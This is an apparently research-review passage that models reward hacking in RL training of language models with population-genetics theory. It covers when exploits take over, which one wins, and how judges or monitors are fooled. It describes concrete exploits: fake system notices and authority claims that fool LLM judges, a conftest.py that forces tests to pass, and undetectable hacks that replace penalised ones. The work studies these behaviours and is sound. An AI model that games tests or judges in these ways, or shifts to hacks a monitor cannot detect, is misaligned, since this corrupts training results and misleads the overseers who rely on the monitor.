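| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
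| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. It was only slightly better at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, with an error score of 7.9% compared with 8.3% for the real runs.

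The two zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never became dominant at the lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues set the onset to the final step if a run does not reach it, so all such runs get the same value and match exactly. The errors for the early end of the distribution are also zero, which would be unlikely if even one of the ten real runs had reached onset. SimHack appears to have correctly predicted the absence of onsets, but this row can't be used to judge its precision. Without the row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

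A simulator can predict onset better than real runs can because the median of five runs varies quite a lot by chance. The medians in the test set vary in the same way. If onset times roughly follow a normal distribution, even someone who knew each recipe's true median would miss the median of five new runs by about 70% of the baseline's error, or 19% over the seven informative recipes. SimHack's error of 12.9% is lower, presumably in part by luck, so the test is too noisy to show how large SimHack's real error is.

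SimHack saves compute when there are many recipes to compare. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Sampling the starting probabilities takes extra compute, but the developer has to do it only once for each starting model.

These results support treating the spread of an exploit as random sampling followed by reinforcement, but they do not test Haldane's 2s or the logarithmic takeover time. SimHack learns its growth terms from real runs, so it could fit well whether the time to onset depends on ln(1/p0), on 1/p0 or on something in between. It also cannot represent extinction, because it raises any starting probability of zero to a small positive value.

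The collected runs could provide a more direct test, since they include the responses from every step. Researchers could check whether runs with more early exploit rollouts reach onset sooner by the amount the formula predicts, and whether the log-odds rise linearly. Deng and colleagues plan to release the data.

SimHack also needs earlier runs in the same environment, with problems from the same pool. A developer can use it to estimate when a known exploit will take over under a new recipe, but not to discover an exploit that never appeared in those runs.

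### How large the spread is in practice

The baseline errors give a rough idea of how much repeated runs differ. For normally distributed onset times, the medians of two sets of five runs differ on average by about 0.6 standard deviations. An average difference of 27% would therefore mean a standard deviation of around 45% of the onset time. The same calculation gives about 15% for the easiest-first recipe and over 70% for the one that leaves the most-hacked problems until last. These figures are crude because each is based on ten runs and some runs may not have reached onset.

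Even so, the spread appears to be several times larger than the 8 to 15% that the formula gives for Qwen3-4B. The gap could be explained if rewarded exploits were rarer than the starting share of 0.09% suggests. That share includes failed attempts to hack, and if only a tenth of the early attempts earned a reward, the predicted standard deviation would rise from 7–14 steps to 20–44 steps. Competition from honest answers could also have increased the variation due to chance.

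Experiments with a larger supply of rewarded rollouts do show a smaller spread in onset. In six of their runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two exploits, and the one that took off first started with an average of 3.2 to 4.6 rewarded rollouts per step. The six runs form three pairs with the same judge and planted exploits but different seeds. Hacking set in at steps 60 and 50 in the first pair, 40 and 40 in the second, and 60 and 50 in the third. The formula predicts a standard deviation of only 2 to 3 steps, but they measured hacking every ten steps, so they could not have detected differences much smaller than ten steps. The comparison is loose because the model, task and definition of onset all differ from those of the LeetCode runs.

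### What brings the onset forward or delays it

Deng and colleagues found that drawing more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier, and they suggest that this is because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But at a starting share of 0.09%, the first attempt appears after four or five steps with 16 rollouts per prompt and after about one step with 64, so faster discovery saves only a few steps.

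Stronger selection could save many more, because going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group roughly doubles the growth rate of a rare exploit when it is the only way to pass. The larger group has no such effect on problems where honest attempts often pass. Comparing 64 rollouts for each of 16 prompts with 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts could separate the two explanations. Both designs draw 1,024 rollouts per step, but only the first has larger groups.

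A higher initial hacking rate did not always bring an earlier onset. This is expected if the starting models also differ in how fast the exploit grows. Under constant selection, an exploit that starts at 1% with s = 0.05 reaches one half after 92 steps, while one that starts at 0.1% with s = 0.1 takes 69. Such reversals should be rarer under a plain policy gradient, since an exploit that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times the advantage to reach one half equally soon.

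The learning rate has the most predictable effect. If s is proportional to the learning rate, reducing the rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 makes the takeover about 2.3 times as long. An onset at step 80 to 100 would then move to between steps 190 and 230. The runs with Qwen3-4B in the main environment lasted 193 steps on average, so the missing onsets at the lower rate are roughly as expected.

### The order of the problems

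Developers often train on easy problems first because this can help a model learn. In Deng and colleagues' runs, that order led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives did. They suggest this happens because the difficult problems are grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

This is compatible with the later onset that Wong and colleagues found with easier problems. They replaced difficult problems with easier ones, whereas an easy-first order keeps all the difficult problems and groups them together. In a long series of difficult problems, an exploit has a large advantage at every step and can compound without interruption.

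Part of the effect may arise because t50 depends on the hacking rate among the problems in one step. If the model hacks more on difficult problems, a batch of only difficult problems can pass 50% while the average over the whole set is still below 50%. A random order mixes easy and difficult problems, so its batches stay closer to the average. Evaluating every run on the same fixed set of problems would remove this part of the effect.

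Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose problem orders that might delay hacking. They designed candidates by hand, simulated them and used the four most promising in training. For comparison, they trained with four other orders: random, easiest problems first, most-hacked problems first, and most-hacked problems last. Over all eight orders, the predicted and observed median onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

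The four chosen orders reached onset, the point where hacking became dominant, 96.6% later on average. Their rate of correct answers without hacking, measured before onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. A developer who stops training at onset would therefore get a longer run and a slightly better model.

It is less clear how much of the delay is due to the simulator, SimHack. The researchers had designed the candidate orders to postpone hacking, and they did not train with any that SimHack rejected. Training with a few of the rejected orders would have shown whether SimHack can pick out the best designs or whether most of the hand-made ones would have done well.

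SimHack can also rank problems by how much a rewarded hack on each one raises hacking on the others. In the second environment, responses to the three highest-ranked problems used crude shortcuts. One returned fixed answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. A developer could inspect or remove high-ranked problems before training, although the ranks are estimates from the fitted simulator, not measured effects of removing a problem.

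### A forecast from exposure alone

A much simpler forecast needs only exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploit rollouts per step at the start. Lyu and colleagues fitted a line to the first exploit to take off in each of 12 runs, which gives

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

where x is the exposure and t the step at which hacking sets in. They define this step as the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the exploit's share of responses is at least five percentage points above its starting value, so it usually comes before t50. The scatter around the line was wide. A typical run deviated by a factor of about 1.5, and the 90% window runs from roughly half the predicted step to almost twice that step.

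The researchers recorded predictions for further runs before training them. The table shows the six runs with two planted exploits.

| Exposure | Predicted step | 90% window | Observed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 82 | 44–153 | 60 |
| 3.37 | 81 | 43–151 | 50 |
| 4.33 | 62 | 33–117 | 40 |
| 4.55 | 59 | 32–111 | 40 |
| 3.23 | 84 | 45–158 | 60 |
| 3.66 | 74 | 40–139 | 50 |

All six onsets fell within their predicted windows, but all were early, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step. Sampling noise would have scattered them on both sides of the prediction, so the line must be systematically off for these runs. These runs needed about as many rewards as the earlier ones (378 to 670) but collected them faster. Between the start of training and onset, the exploits earned rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times their initial rate, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the runs used to fit the line.

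Exposure measures the initial supply but not how quickly training increases it. The leading exploit grew faster in these runs than in the earlier ones, possibly because these runs each had only two planted exploits instead of fourteen.

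## Which exploit wins when several can be found?

The formulas so far describe one exploit at a time, but a flawed scoring program often has several weaknesses. On the arithmetic puzzle Khalifa and colleagues used, one model almost always cheated by rewriting the test, while another always changed the target. Biologists have a theory for a similar case, in which several beneficial mutations spread at once.

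### Clonal interference

Bacteria and other asexual organisms inherit their whole genome from one parent, so two beneficial mutations that arise in separate lineages cannot both spread to the whole population. Desai and Fisher use the term clonal interference for one form of this conflict, in which a moderately beneficial mutation starts to spread but a stronger one, which arose later in an individual without the first, displaces it. Gerrish and Lenski analysed this process in 1998.

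Interference is common when the next lasting mutation arrives before the previous one has spread. In Desai and Fisher's model, this happens when the wait for a lasting mutation, 1/(NUs), is shorter than the time it takes to spread, (1/s) ln(Ns). The table compares these two times for the earlier example with an advantage of 5%.

| Population size N | Average wait (generations) | Rise to one half (generations) | Lasting mutations that arise during one rise |
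|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,070 | 230 | 0.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 107 | 276 | 2.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 11 | 322 | 30 |

Most mutations spread alone in the smallest population, but in the largest, about 30 others establish while the first is still spreading. The stronger ones then displace the weaker ones, unless they all have the same advantage, in which case they grow together and none takes over.

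An established mutation is unlikely to be lost by chance, but a fitter one can still outcompete it. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* describes three evolution experiments in which 74 of the identified mutations (63%) fell from their peak frequency, and 42 of those 74 had disappeared by the end.

In sexual organisms, recombination can bring both mutations together on one chromosome. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* (Stephan and Laurent, 2026) calculates how long such a combination takes to spread. Suppose the weaker mutation has an advantage of 10%, the stronger one has an advantage of 20%, and the population is 20,000. If the stronger mutation arises on a chromosome that already carries the weaker one, the pair takes over in about 100 generations. If it arises on a different chromosome while the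 weaker one is still rare, the pair can take about 200.

### How exploits get in each other's way

Exploits compete for the same total probability, and they reduce one another's advantage just as honest passes do. In a group of 16, eight successful uses of exploit A cut the advantage of a single successful use of exploit B from 3.87 to 0.88.

Once A fills the groups, B can gain only if A sometimes fails. If the verifier accepts A 60% of the time and B 90% of the time, a rare B still has an advantage of about 0.6.

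Some rewards allow exploits to spread together, much as recombination does for mutations. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. On some questions, the model earned an extra 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". Without a countermeasure, it came to use both "indeed" and "actually" frequently. With a pass-or-fail reward, a second exploit in the same response would earn nothing extra.

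### Ten times rarer, but twice as strong

In an earlier example, an exploit that started at 1% with s = 0.05 (call it A) took longer to reach one half than one that started at 0.1% with s = 0.10 (B). Suppose that both now appear in the same run. If both selection coefficients stay constant, the logarithm of B's share divided by A's rises by 0.05 per step. B therefore catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{s_B - s_A} = \frac{2.30}{0.05} \approx 46 \text{ steps}$$

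Each exploit then has a share of about 8%. A peaks at 14% at about step 69, and B reaches 50% at about step 72.

The catch-up time depends on the ratio of the two exploits' starting shares, not on how rare both are. If both started a hundred times rarer, B would still catch up at step 46, when each had a share of about 0.1%. A developer watching the hacking rate would then see only B's takeover.

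The result changes if an exploit's growth rate rises with its share, as it does under a policy gradient. The takeover times calculated earlier show how much stronger B must be to reach a share of one half as soon as A does, if each spreads alone from these starting shares.

| Update rule | How many times stronger B must be |
|---|---|
| Constant selection | 1.5 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 3.2 |
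| GRPO, groups of 16 | 8.2 |
| Plain policy gradient | 9.4 |

With twice the strength, B wins under constant selection but loses under the other three rules. Under a plain policy gradient, the exploit with the largest product of share and strength should spread first.

### Fourteen ways to fool a judge

Lyu and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind with their exposure score, which multiplies an exploit's starting share by the judge's false-positive rate for that exploit. In population-genetic terms, the starting share is supply and the false-positive rate is selection.

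They used 14 kinds of worthless answer, including lone symbols, random characters, fake system notices and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. To control the supply of each kind, they replaced some of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's own correct answers with worthless ones and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 2,000 examples. They divided the 14 kinds into three groups, in which each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses over three seeds so that each kind had each dose once.

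To measure selection, they submitted one fixed example of each kind to seven judges on 471 mathematics problems, except for random characters, where they used a fresh string each time. The judges' false-positive rates differed greatly.

| Judge | False-positive rates |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | "{" 63%, "Thought process:" 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "{" 13%, "Thought process:" 37% |
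| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | empty explanation 90%, claim of authority 61%, fake system notice 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "{" 69%, "Thought process:" 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | "{" 85%, "Thought process:" 3%, fake system notice 0.6% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | no more than 0.4% for any kind |

At least one exploit took off in 12 of the 36 main runs. The next table shows how often each score gave its highest rank to the exploit that took off first. It also gives the AUC for separating exploits that took off from the rest in the 24 runs with the four core judges.

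| Score recorded or calculated from the start of training | First exploit ranked highest | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share × false-positive rate (exposure) | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Starting share alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Starting share × expected advantage | 12 of 12 | 0.993 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest share nor the highest false-positive rate. These runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned models. The nine takeovers with the core judges also involved only four of the 14 kinds.

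The researchers also varied selection while keeping supply the same. They used R1-Distill-Verifier and the model it came from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to judge runs that began with identical policies. On hard problems, exploits took off in all three runs with R1-Distill-Verifier but in only one with DeepSeek's model. R1-Distill-Verifier judged ordinary answers more accurately, so overall accuracy would have been a misleading guide to which judge was more vulnerable to exploits.

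The evidence on supply supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. With the core judges, out of 112 opportunities at each dose, no exploit took off at the lowest dose, two did at the middle dose and seven did at the highest (trend test, p = 0.056). When the researchers left out the worthless answers, none of three runs led to hacking, compared with all three matching runs that included them.

### Supply and selection in these runs

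An exploit gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response, so its false-positive rate is not quite a selection coefficient. On easy problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67% of all responses during the first ten steps, compared with 19 to 23% on hard problems. No exploit took off on the easy problems, even with exposures as high as 9.4 rewarded rollouts per step. The expected-advantage score subtracts the average acceptance rate, which probably explains its higher AUC.

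In these runs, the product of supply and selection more likely describes growth than a wait, since a policy gradient makes an exploit's growth rate proportional to both its share and its advantage. The similar product in genetics, about 2NUs, is the rate at which lasting mutations of a given kind arise, so it describes a wait for one successful copy. These runs involved hardly any wait. Every exploit that took off first in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92, so it earned about two rewards in an average step from the start.

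Constant selection fits less well. It predicts that an exploit's takeover time is proportional to the logarithm of one over its starting share, divided by how far its acceptance rate exceeds the average. Lyu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between this quantity and the observed times. Exposure did somewhat better, at −0.84 (negative because higher exposure means an earlier takeover), but the difference is small given only 14 takeovers.

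The plain policy-gradient law and the square-root law for GRPO with large groups both predict every winner in the main runs, so the winners alone can't distinguish them. Any score combining the logarithms of the starting share and the false-positive rate predicted every winner if it gave the first between 0.46 and 1.66 times the weight of the second. The plain policy gradient implies a relative weight of 1 and the square-root law 0.5, both within that range. Only the takeover times, discussed earlier, favour the plain policy gradient.

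The early growth of an exploit's share fits less neatly. It had a correlation of 0.28 with the exploit's false-positive rate and almost none (−0.04) with exposure, although a policy gradient should make exploits with more exposure grow faster. Exploits that the judge usually rejects could hide this relationship. They become rarer, and under a policy gradient they do so faster if they start out common, but exposure cannot be negative, so it cannot reflect these losses.

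### A better-accepted exploit can take over later

Competition between exploits is easiest to see in the six runs with only two planted exploits. In four of them, the researchers paired a common exploit with a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. In the other two, the exploit that the judge accepted more often was only slightly rarer.

| More common exploit (share, false-positive rate) | Better-accepted exploit (share, false-positive rate) | Took off first | Took off later |
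|---|---|---|---|
| claim of authority (2.1%, 61%) | empty explanation (0.6%, 90%) | claim of authority, step 60 | none |
| claim of authority (2.2%, 61%) | empty explanation (0.4%, 90%) | claim of authority, step 50 | empty explanation, step 70 |
| "{" (2.5%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
| "{" (2.6%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.6%, 86%) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
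| fake system notice (1.9%, 30%) | empty explanation (1.4%, 90%) | empty explanation, step 60 | none |
| fake system notice (2.0%, 30%) | empty explanation (1.6%, 90%) | empty explanation, step 50 | none |

Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take off first in all six runs. Constant selection would have done worse. Based on the published rates, it predicts that the empty explanation would take off first in the runs in the top two rows, though only narrowly in the second.

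In three of the first four runs, the exploit that the judge accepts more often later replaced the winner. This is close to clonal interference, except that both exploits were present from the start. Lyu and colleagues attribute the change to the rising average reward. Early on, the judge accepts only about a fifth of responses, so both exploits do better than average and the more common one earns reward faster. Once that exploit fills most groups, the average approaches its own acceptance rate, and only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can still spread. In all six of their runs with a second takeover, including three outside this table, the second exploit had the higher false-positive rate.

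Competition alone doesn't explain how quickly two of the replacements arrived. The researchers' formula for the first takeover, applied to the second exploits, gives about step 317 for the empty explanation (observed at step 70) and steps 190 and 225 for "Thought process:" (observed at steps 50 and 170). Both exploits in each pair are short answers without any working, so reinforcing one may have made the other more likely through the model's shared weights, though no one has tested this.

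In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the empty explanation more often than the claim of authority, and the empty explanation started out more common than in the second run. It still disappeared from the model's responses before it could replace the claim of authority. In the second run, which had the same judge and planted exploits, the favoured exploit took over. Chance may explain the difference, although the two runs also started from separately fine-tuned models.

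### Three exploits planted together

In the open replication of Anthropic's experiment, Golechha and colleagues also gave models a choice by leaving three loopholes in their programming environment. A model could end the program early with a success code, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a file named `conftest.py` that changes the reported test result to "passed".

The researchers' published hacking rates combine the three exploits, so they show that hacking spread in many runs, but not which exploit was responsible or whether one displaced another. The researchers have released some of the rollouts, so others might be able to count the exploits separately.

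They suggest that a model trained with so few exploits may simply memorize each one, while a greater variety might teach it a general habit of looking for exploits. If so, rewarding one exploit could help others spread, and exposure scores calculated separately for each exploit would not account for all of their growth.

### Removing the leading exploit

Blocking one exploit also removes a competitor of the others. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs while always rejecting one kind of worthless answer. In two runs they blocked the kind with the highest false-positive rate, which had not won, and the original winner won again. In the other two they blocked the winner, and a different exploit took off only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

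In one of those two runs, the exploit with the next-highest exposure won, as predicted. In the other, the fake system notice had more exposure, but the claim of authority won. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of all responses at the start, so the notice had almost no advantage.

Ward and colleagues found a similar replacement with an imperfect monitor. They trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzle after the same kind of fine-tuning that Khalifa and colleagues used. At the start, 2.0% of responses substituted a fake test that always passes, 1.6% removed the check that each number appears exactly once, and 0.8% switched to an easier problem. Without a countermeasure, most responses eventually used the fake test.

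The researchers then penalized every fake test and no other exploit. The model stopped using fake tests, but about 26% of its responses now removed the check on the numbers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor could not detect the new exploit, so a developer relying on the monitor could have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

The fake test and its replacement each began as the most common exploit still available, as exposure would suggest if pass rates were similar. The starting shares of 2.0% and 1.6% are too close to explain the fake test's dominance on their own. The fake test may have spread more easily because it works with any answer, while a model that only removes the check must still reach the target number.

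Their own method, gradient routing, provides evidence that the fake test had kept the other exploits from spreading. It leaves the reward unchanged but confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a set of added weights, which the developer removes after training. With those weights still in place, fake tests rose to as much as 38% of responses, and the undetectable exploits did not spread. Ward and colleagues suggest that undetectable hacks have a smaller advantage when the model already uses detectable ones. Honest answers improved in these runs, which would also have reduced that advantage.

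Ward and colleagues saw the same shift in six simpler environments, where penalizing the detectable forms of a hack left a small model using the undetectable forms almost exclusively. They deliberately chose environments in which penalties would fail this way, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary training.
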